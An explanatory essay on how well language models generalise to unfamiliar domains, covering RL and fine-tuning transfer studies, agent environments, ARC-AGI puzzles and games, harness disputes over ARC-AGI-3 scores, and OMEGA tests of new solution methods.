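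Supervised fine-tuning again did more harm than RL. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10. Both scored 0% on a test that asks only for "Yes" or "No", where guessing would do far better, so they must have stopped giving answers in an accepted form. But fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on graduate-level science from 42.4% to 56.1%, a larger gain than RL produced.

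### How a preference could spread

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of why the same training can help on one task and hurt on another. In their account, the model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or checking every case, and then carries it out. RL rewards the strategies that work on the training problems, so the model becomes more likely to pick them, both on those problems and on other prompts that it represents in a similar way.

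To make this precise, they describe each prompt x by a list of numbers φ(x). The overlap between a new prompt x′ and a training problem xᵢ is

cᵢ = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / |φ(xᵢ)|²

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An identical prompt has an overlap of 1, and one with nothing in common has an overlap of 0. Let bᵢ be the probability of picking a given strategy on training problem i before training, and aᵢ the probability afterwards. On the new prompt,

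new probability ∝ old probability × (a₁/b₁)^c₁ × (a₂/b₂)^c₂ × …

with one factor for each training problem. The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled so that the probabilities of all the strategies add up to 1.

Suppose that on some new prompt a model picks strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Each strategy's total is the sum of the overlaps of all the training problems on which it works. In the theory's limiting case, only the strategies with the highest total keep a nonzero probability, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same. If A and B tie for the highest total, C drops to zero, and dividing the old probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B.

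How this affects the model's success depends on which strategies work on the new prompt. If only B works, the chance of picking a working strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.375, although the model has never practised on such a prompt. If only C works, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero. If both B and C work, it falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though B has become more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning does more harm in this theory because it strengthens only the strategies used in the teacher's solutions. If the teacher always used A, the model would lose B as well as C. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why imitating a Qwen teacher harmed Gemma more than the smaller Qwen model, whose strategies were probably closer to the teacher's.

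The drop to zero assumes that training runs until the model stops changing and that the penalty for departing from its original behaviour is vanishingly small. Real training stops earlier. Suppose the model trains on a single problem, starting with the same three probabilities, and training cuts C from 20% to 2% on that problem while raising A and B in proportion. On a new prompt with an overlap of ½, C falls from 20% only to about 7%, and B rises from 30% to 35%. The model would still use C occasionally, so it may appear to have forgotten C when it has only become less likely to use it.

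The tie between A and B is also a special case. When there are many training problems and their overlaps vary, two strategies will generally tie only if they work on the same problems. If A's total were even slightly higher than B's, only A would remain in the limiting case.

The other assumptions are strong too. The theory assumes that the list of strategies never grows and that the numbers in φ stay fixed, whereas training a real network changes how it represents prompts. The training problems must not overlap, although the researchers say that a weaker condition would be enough. It must also be possible to adjust the model so that it favours the correct answers on all of them at once. To turn the chance of picking a working strategy into a success rate, the theory also assumes that training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new prompt. If the model carries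 out B correctly 80% of the time and only B works, its success rate rises from 24% to 30%.

The theory can account for both Qwen's results and Gemma's, but it did not predict them. The researchers did not measure how much their mathematics problems overlapped with the other tests, so the theory would have fitted a rise or a fall on those tests equally well. They did compare Qwen's solutions before and after RL and found that its mix of strategies had changed. Their best examples of forgetting fit the theory less well. In the axolotl example, the model failed to stop, and calling that a matter of strategy stretches the word. The main idea still seems plausible, and it would explain why comparing the subjects of two domains is a poor way to predict transfer between them. If it is right, a developer should ask whether the two domains reward the same ways of working.

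### From a box puzzle to a laboratory

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment and see the result of each action. It uses four environments described in text. In one, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In another, the puzzle Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The other two simulate household chores and experiments in a science laboratory.

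The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. It could do almost nothing in the laboratory environment at first, so they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from that environment and some of its own attempts at shopping and household tasks. They then used RL to train separate copies, each in one environment, and tested each copy in the other three.

| RL training | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
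|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

In the version with fine-tuning, every score in an unpractised environment fell after RL. The group also ran a version that left out the fine-tuning and the laboratory. Across both versions, 16 of the 18 scores in unpractised environments fell after RL, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

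Training on Sokoban lowered a model's score in the laboratory from 18.0% to 13.0%, and training on household tasks lowered it to 10.0%. Liu and colleagues point out that the Sokoban model did better even though the household simulation is more realistic and much more like a laboratory. The model trained in the shop did slightly better than either.

The amount of training also matters. The household model had improved by about 61 points at its own tasks and the Sokoban model by only 36, so perhaps the Sokoban model had changed less. The researchers trained it for twice as long, until it had gained about 68 points. It still did better than the household model in the shop, scoring 36.9% against 30.5%, but its laboratory score fell to 9.7% and it lost its advantage there.

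Liu and colleagues looked at two properties that might explain which environments do the least harm. They measured the richness of an environment by the average length of the text describing each state, and the complexity of planning by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The laboratory and Sokoban have both fairly long descriptions and long attempts, and training in them preserved other skills best. The shop has long descriptions but needs fewer steps. The household has long attempts, but its descriptions are only about half as long as Sokoban's, and it ranked last. Four environments that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this explanation, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

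They were able to test richness directly, though, by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw in half of the training attempts, while keeping the goals, actions and rewards the same. In a household task, for example, the text might mention that a wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a page from an online shop. A model that has to pick out what matters from a cluttered description should rely less on the exact wording of one environment.

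Compared with the same training without clutter, the added clutter raised the models' combined scores in unpractised environments by 7% after household training, 33% after shop training and 6% after Sokoban training. A model ended up better than before RL in only one case. After shop training with clutter, it completed 25.8% of household tasks, compared with 21.9% before RL and 17.0% after ordinary shop training. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the ranking because only the clutter differed. It shows that richer descriptions can reduce forgetting, but not that they account for all the differences between the four environments.

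Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped a model keep its other skills. Without written reasoning, the Sokoban model improved by 61 points at Sokoban instead of 36, but its score on household tasks was 9.2% instead of 20.0%. The researchers think a model that acts without reasoning learns shortcuts that work in one environment and fail in others. If so, this is the same problem as in the example of the camels and the sand, because the model scored higher in training with a rule that generalises less well.

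### What about models trained in many domains?

Most of these studies trained a fairly small model further in a single domain and then tested it in others. Developers of leading models train them in many domains and can add training in any domain where they find performance getting worse. The experiments with invented mathematical functions also suggest that training in one domain is the hardest case, since small transformers memorised the tasks when given few and learned a general method when given many. A small model's decline in other domains after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence about what a leading model can do in an unfamiliar domain. It is, however, a good reason to expect trouble if a developer trains any model heavily in one domain and tests it only there.

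Studies with more than one training domain show that broad training helps a model keep its skills in the domains it covers when the model is later trained on something else. In the agent experiments, RL on Sokoban cut the shop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the earlier fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% after fine-tuning that included the shop. The fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and the Sokoban score became more vulnerable. RL in the shop left that score almost unchanged without the fine-tuning, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

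Some evidence also suggests that broader training brings real gains. When Ziheng Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its AIME 2024 score rose to 46.2%, compared with 33.1% after the same number of steps on mathematics alone. It also did better than the mathematics-only model on 8 of the 11 tests outside both subjects. But it still did worse than the original model at calling tools, following instructions and spotting false statements.

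Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested their six-domain models on two collections held out of training. On LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, their 32-billion-weight model scored 34.3%, compared with 28.8% and 28.3% for two models trained on mathematics. Their smaller model scored 18.6%, below the 19.8% of the best comparison model, which was trained mainly on science and mathematics and was also better at following instructions. Size may matter, but the comparison models also had different training data, so these two results aren't enough to show whether it does.

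A more recent experiment tried to teach a model to learn from a book, a skill that should be useful in any domain. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-weight model advanced mathematics textbooks with the solutions to the exercises removed. The model could look at the table of contents, search for keywords and read sections while it worked on a proof. Another language model judged the proofs, and RL rewarded those that passed, with a bonus if the model had used the book.

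Kong and colleagues left all textbooks on probability and statistics out of this training. On exercises from those books, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.8% to 86.7%, a gain of 30 points, nearly as large as the 32-point gain on new exercises from the training books. Part of the gain came from the model getting better at writing proofs in general. Without access to the books, the trained model proved 71.7% of all the test exercises, compared with 55.7% for the original model. With the books, the trained model proved 79.5%.

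Outside mathematics, the gains were much smaller. The trained model improved by 1.7 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents to answer difficult questions, and by 2.3 points on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt. These gains are small given that both tests call for the habit the training was meant to teach, but the model had trained for only 50 steps, on one kind of book and one kind of exercise.

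## How do models fare on tasks designed to be new to them?

Kong and colleagues could keep books on probability out of their model's reinforcement learning, but the model had probably read a good deal about it during pretraining. Most of the language-model experiments described so far share this weakness. To test the common view more directly, researchers try to design tasks that no model has trained on. They do this in several ways, but none guarantees that a task is new to the model.

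### Ways to make a task new

The simplest way to make a test new to a model is to keep the questions secret. This stops the model from memorising the answers, but it does not stop a developer from training on similar questions. Secrecy also weakens over time, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps two hidden sets for each of its recent tests. It uses the semi-private set for commercial models, accepting a small risk of leaks, and saves the fully private set for its competition.

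Testers can also use problems that arose only recently. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a computer security test that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100% on the original version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Information about those flaws may have been in both models' training data, so OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. On this version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

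Some of the drop may be due to the newer flaws being harder to exploit, rather than to memorisation. GPT-6 Astra's score on the recent flaws was about seven times its predecessor's, so its lead on the original test can't have come only from remembering more old flaws.

A third method is to change a rule in a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic 38 + 24 is 62, but in base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 63. A model that answers 62 to the base-nine question has probably fallen back on a memorised habit. The original task serves as a control, because it shows whether the model can add at all. But people also fall back on old habits, so a lower score on the altered version does not by itself set models apart from people.

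Many of the physics problems in TheoPhysEval were designed to be new to the models, and the best models of October 2026 solved nearly all of them. Earlier reasoning models made mistakes more easily. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* mentions a medical study in which DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025, failed on questions that had been only slightly reworded.

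Programming languages allow a similar test. A tester can ask for a familiar program, such as one that sorts a list, in a language that few people use or that the tester has made up. A computer can check the result, and since the sorting method is the same in any language, a failure suggests that the model had trouble with the language. But the result depends heavily on what else the model is given. If the prompt includes a manual, the test measures whether the model can learn from a text. Without a manual, it mostly measures how much of the language was in the training data, and a model could succeed in an invented language only by trial and error.

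All these methods change one part of a domain and leave the rest familiar. The ARC-AGI tests go further, with a new rule for every puzzle and, in recent tests, entirely new games.

### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in the first two ARC-AGI tests shows a few examples, usually about three, of a coloured input grid turned into an output grid by an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts to get every cell right.

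Here is a simple made-up puzzle of this kind. In the first example, the input has three blue rectangles on a black background, and in the output the leftmost one, which is also the largest, has turned red. The rule could be "recolour the leftmost" or "recolour the largest". In the second example, the largest rectangle is on the right and turns red, which rules out "leftmost". The third example has a thin rectangle eight cells tall and a square of nine cells. The square turns red, so "largest" must mean having the most cells, not being the tallest. The test input has five rectangles in new places, and the solver has to return the grid with only the largest in red.

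The next puzzle would have a completely different rule. Solvers need only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children generally have before age four. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

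Machines took years to do well on the ARC puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The competition entries, whose developers must publish their code, have also improved quickly. Their best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24% in 2025. Faisal reports that on 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced a winning score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen, and that three other teams passed 85%.

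Chollet and colleagues had warned in January that scores on these puzzles may partly reflect a new kind of overfitting, in which a model knows the format well from training, as Gemini 3 evidently did. They say they cannot tell how much this familiarity helped, or whether any developer trained for it on purpose.

The objection is serious for ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. By practising on the public puzzles, a model could have learned the components that designers tend to build rules from, though not the rule for a particular private puzzle. Solving a private puzzle would then be closer to combining known skills than to entering an unknown domain.

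But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after the puzzles came out. The public puzzles had been available to train on all that time.

### A game without instructions

The Foundation responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a picture of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

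The game labelled cd82, for example, has a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the picture is a target to copy and that the container's direction determines where the paint goes. The player must therefore turn the container the right way before pouring.

To make the games unfamiliar, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable drawings such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games. Each game has several levels and more than one mechanism, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A player who presses keys at random should complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries, though the first level, which serves as a tutorial, is sometimes easier.

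Each completed level earns a score that depends on how many actions the player took:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A model can score slightly above 100% on a single level, but not on a whole game. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 12 scores 69%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure to limit the cost. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21.

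This makes low totals easy to misread. A model that completed only the first of six levels in every game, taking twice as many actions as the human figure, would score just 1.2% overall. A model scoring below 1% may therefore have completed some levels, but it hardly ever got past the opening ones with any efficiency.

The human figures come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. For each level, the Foundation used the median number of actions among those who completed it, so the figure describes a typical successful player.

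The Foundation's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten people completed each one. Six or more completed many of the games, but the average person would not complete them all. A model that matches the human figure on every level therefore does considerably better than an average person would across the whole test.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next two leading models, in May, scored no better. Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which excludes the public games.

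| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

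(The list of results does not name the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the figure is far above its standard score and the list gives the higher score for the other models too.)

To learn why the spring models did so badly, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their games and the accompanying written reasoning. The most common problem was that a model noticed what individual actions did but never worked out how to combine them. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by the fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container before using the paint.

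Both models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted parts of a game called ls20 as bricks and a paddle and identified it as the arcade game Breakout, although ls20 is about combinations of keys. The models misidentified other games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. The common view predicts these errors. The models had plenty of knowledge about games, and when a new game did not fit that knowledge, they applied the most similar game they had learned about.

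Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding the game. In ka59, which requires the player to push shapes into matching places, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking would teleport its character. The first level was so simple that it finished anyway, in 37 actions. It treated this success as proof of its theory, applied the theory to the second level and never recovered. By contrast, GPT-5.5 found the right idea in a game with mirrored movement but kept generating alternatives instead of acting on it.

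GPT-6 Astra did what these models had failed to do. ARC Prize reports that it turned its observations into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the state of the game and planning moves. For a game like cd82, such notes might record which way the container points, how each key changes that, and which cells each direction would paint. A player with these rules can plan a sequence of moves without trying them first, which probably helps explain how GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

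The notes alone are weak evidence of understanding, because a model can write down wrong rules, as Opus 4.7 did with its teleporting character. But GPT-6 Astra's rules must have been mostly right, since it could not have won so efficiently across 55 different games by acting on false ones.

### Is memory outside help?

The largest dispute about these scores concerns the harness, the software used to run the model in the test. When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, its harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the model could see its earlier actions and some short notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

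The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the resulting 7.8% "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation, based on running the same model with two settings changed. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it.

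In OpenAI's own tests, the two settings together raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, the game with the container, with the new settings, whereas no leading model on the leaderboard had solved any level after the first.

OpenAI's starting figure of 13.3% is well above the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured, so the two groups probably used different games or conditions. For the same reason, it is risky to compare OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize reported for Claude Opus 5, as many people did at the time. A table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra makes a similar comparison, between the new model's 99.9% with the two settings on and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with them off. A footnote explains the settings, but the table makes the improvement look larger than it was.

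Chollet responded by separating two kinds of harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built for this test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores for models with such settings. One score uses the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

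The model and the harness both made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, and neither could have produced it alone. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which was still twice the best score from July. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol got no higher than 38.3%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in giving the harness the credit.

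It seems fair to preserve a model's reasoning between moves, because the people at the test centre also remembered why they had pressed each key. The harness gives the model only its own earlier observations and reasoning from the game, so it adds no information about the rules. It also made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run, at about $17,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000 at the highest level of reasoning effort.

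The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model performs when it can keep only its own notes. More reasoning before each action partly made up for the lost memory. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. The choice of harness also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but loses by about 2 when both can keep their reasoning.

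Some other harnesses clearly do give outside help. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which one model plays the games and writes manuals for others. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after reading manuals by GPT-5.6. This is evidence about whether models can teach each other, but the games were no longer unknown to Gemini once it had read the manuals.

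Engineers can also help a model by building a harness for it. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. This shows that the model could read the pictures and send its moves correctly, so the format had not been the obstacle. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the same harness, which shows that a harness that works very well on one unfamiliar game may not help on another.

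In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent AVO, using Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. AVO was originally a system for improving programs that run on graphics chips. It can write and run code and keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when it stops making progress. NVIDIA compares AVO's score with 30% for the model alone and concludes that the design of the whole system matters as much as the model.

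The comparison is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, which are considerably harder than the public ones, so part of the gap probably comes from the choice of games. Engineers can also study the public games while they adapt a system to them. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. AVO did far more than replay moves, but only a run on hidden games could show how much of its success would carry over to games its engineers hadn't seen.

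Fairness is also harder to judge for AVO than for preserved reasoning. AVO had no manual, but it had tools for writing and running programs, which the human players lacked. The tools are an unfair advantage when comparing a model's mind with a person's, but they are part of the system when testing whether systems built with current methods can deal with a new domain.

### Had the models learned the format?

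The overfitting that Chollet and colleagues suspected in the grid puzzles could also have happened with the games. Anyone can study the 25 public games, and a developer could have a model write thousands of imitations and train on them. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting. The leading models' scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about four months, which is at least consistent with targeted training.

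OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers only the harness, not the training data. The Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trained its model on.

The choice of hidden games is the best reply to this objection. For ARC-AGI-3 the Foundation reversed the old proportions, with 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of them semi-private and half fully private. It also deliberately made the hidden games harder and gave them mechanisms that overlap little with those in the public games. Training on imitations of the public games would teach a model to explore, test what each key does and look for a goal, but the model would still have to work out what the keys do and what the goal is in each hidden game.

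The effect of the harness is also some evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not already know the games from training. Its score fell from 98.6% to 62.7% at the same level of effort when it lost its reasoning after every action. If it had more or less known the games, the loss should have hurt it less, because it could have recognised the game again each time. It must have depended heavily on things it had worked out during play. This is not conclusive, since even someone who knows a game well needs to remember a plan.

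The semi-private games have also passed through several companies' servers since March, and a company could in principle have kept them. The competition avoids this risk of leaks because its games stay with the Foundation. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to the results of 4 December. The same team had won the preview competition in summer 2025, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%.

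But competition entrants prepare their systems for exactly this format. Their result shows that a system can learn hidden games that have not leaked, but not how much the preparation helped. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, but the games it played might have leaked. Every published result has at least one of these problems. Still, dismissing both scores would require a different explanation for each, and it seems more likely that current systems can learn the rules of small games they have never seen.

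### How far do the games resemble other unknown domains?

Learning an unfamiliar game is a real success in an unknown domain, but the game has features that make learning much easier. Nothing moves while the player thinks, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the screen shows almost everything that matters, though the software tracks some hidden information. The player can restart a level and often undo a move. Somebody has also made sure that people can solve the game in about 20 minutes.

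The order of the levels also helps players learn the games. The first level introduces the basic mechanism in an easy setting, and later levels build on it. The agents trained on Procgen showed that a suitable series of levels can greatly help a learner. In an unfamiliar laboratory, the first problem may not be the easy one, and solving it may not teach a researcher what they need for the second.

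Feedback in the games is also quick and clear, since finishing a level leads straight to the next. The effects of a change in the law or a new treatment for a chronic disease may take years to appear, and other changes in the meantime can hide them. Opus 4.7 drew a false lesson from a single success even with perfect feedback. That mistake would be much easier to make where feedback is slow and noisy, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not measure how often GPT-6 Astra would make it there.

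The designers also deliberately avoided requiring prior knowledge. Nobody needs to know any facts to play cd82, so people and models start roughly level. Most new domains are harder to enter without knowledge. An unfamiliar legal system, for example, has thousands of rules, written in language that presupposes other knowledge, and a newcomer has to find out which rules matter. The games don't test whether a model could cope with that. Models may compare better with people in such domains than in the games, because a system that can read quickly and has read widely would often have an advantage.

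The scoring also counts only actions, so a model loses no points for reasoning at length before each move. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run with a nearly perfect score cost about $17,000, or some $315 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid people at the test centre between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to roughly $20 per game. Counting only actions makes sense in a domain where experiments are expensive and reasoning costs little. Where an answer has to come quickly or cheaply, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over the median player would shrink or disappear.

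## Can models find a kind of solution they were never taught?

A player who has worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game can usually win it by ordinary planning. Some problems require a new method, because the ones the solver knows either fail or take far too long. Sun and colleagues included tests of this transformative kind in both their collections, OMEGA and DELTA, and the small models they trained in 2025 did very badly on most of them.

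### When the learned method stops working

In one part of OMEGA, the training problems ask for the roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. A standard method is to list the possible rational roots and try them. If a fraction in lowest terms is a root, its numerator must divide 240 and its denominator must divide 36. Here 5 is a root, and dividing by x − 5 leaves a quadratic whose roots are 3 and −4/9.

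The matching test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The only possible rational roots are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The solver has to notice that the coefficients fit a special pattern and substitute x = t − 2/t, which reduces the equation to t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. With u = t⁵, this becomes u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u is 8 or −4, and either value gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Every step is ordinary algebra, but nothing in the practised method suggests the substitution.

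OMEGA has seven pairs of this sort. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the familiar half of each pair and tested it on the transformative half. Training often worked very well on the familiar problems. On the transformative ones, where the model had mostly scored below 20% beforehand, its accuracy after training was often 0%. The only notable improvement was 10 percentage points in one setting. The researchers read those solutions and found that the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler test problems.

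In another setting, training made the model worse at the test problems. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after discarding every row that the others can produce by scaling and adding. The training problems used matrices of ordinary numbers, which the solver has to simplify row by row, and accuracy on these rose by 56 percentage points. The test asked for the rank of an n × n chessboard pattern of ones and zeros, which is 2 for any n above 1 because the matrix has only two different rows. The model got 70% of these questions right before training and 40% afterwards.

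These results are less precise than they look, because each setting had only 20 to 50 test problems. A model that could solve 5% of such problems would still score zero on a set of 20 about a third of the time.

The old method does not always fail, either. One test problem asks for the number of paths across a 10 × 10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall blocks all of the third column except its top cell. Every path must reach the top row before it crosses the wall, so the only choice is the row in which to step from the first column to the second, and there are 10 paths. A solver who misses this can still find the answer by writing in each cell the sum of the counts to its left and below it, which takes at most 100 easy additions. A wrong answer to this problem could therefore come from a slip in a long calculation, whereas the polynomial problem requires the new idea.

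The familiar method also solved every training problem, so RL tended to reinforce it and gave the model no incentive to find another. OMEGA therefore tests whether a model will abandon a method that has always worked. A model that fails this test might still be able to learn a new method when only a new method is rewarded.

DELTA's transformative test uses the bouncing-object programs. After training on ordinary motion, the model had to predict objects whose paths repeat perfectly. In one design, an object bounces back and forth between two nested regular polygons that rotate together. If they are squares with a gap of 100 metres between their sides and the object moves at 200 metres per second, each crossing takes half a second. The motion repeats exactly if the squares make a whole number of quarter-turns in that time. A solver who sees this can work out the object's position at any later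 moment with simple arithmetic.

The trained model's score stayed near zero on such problems, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it could not discover the new regularities these problems require. This result is harder to interpret than the polynomial one. A correct simulator would give the right positions without using the fact that the motion repeats, so the programs may have failed because they mishandled the unusual arrangement or let small errors build up over many bounces.

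### Does reinforcement learning create ability or only select it?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether RL can give a model abilities that its base model lacked, even when the reward favours them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the RL methods of the time did not add such abilities. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts.

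The RL-trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

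A base model given hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In one collection of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

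Luck is a much bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. In the later study by Ziheng Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base gave at least one correct answer to every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it had 1,024 attempts at each. Someone guessing at random among four options would do the same for 99% of the questions in 16 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to an average probability of 80%. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own most typical solutions. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's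 reasoning.

An average can hide a few very unlikely steps, though. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token solution is predictable to the base model except one, which it gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks at individual tokens instead. In its main experiment, a base model generated each solution but used the RL-trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

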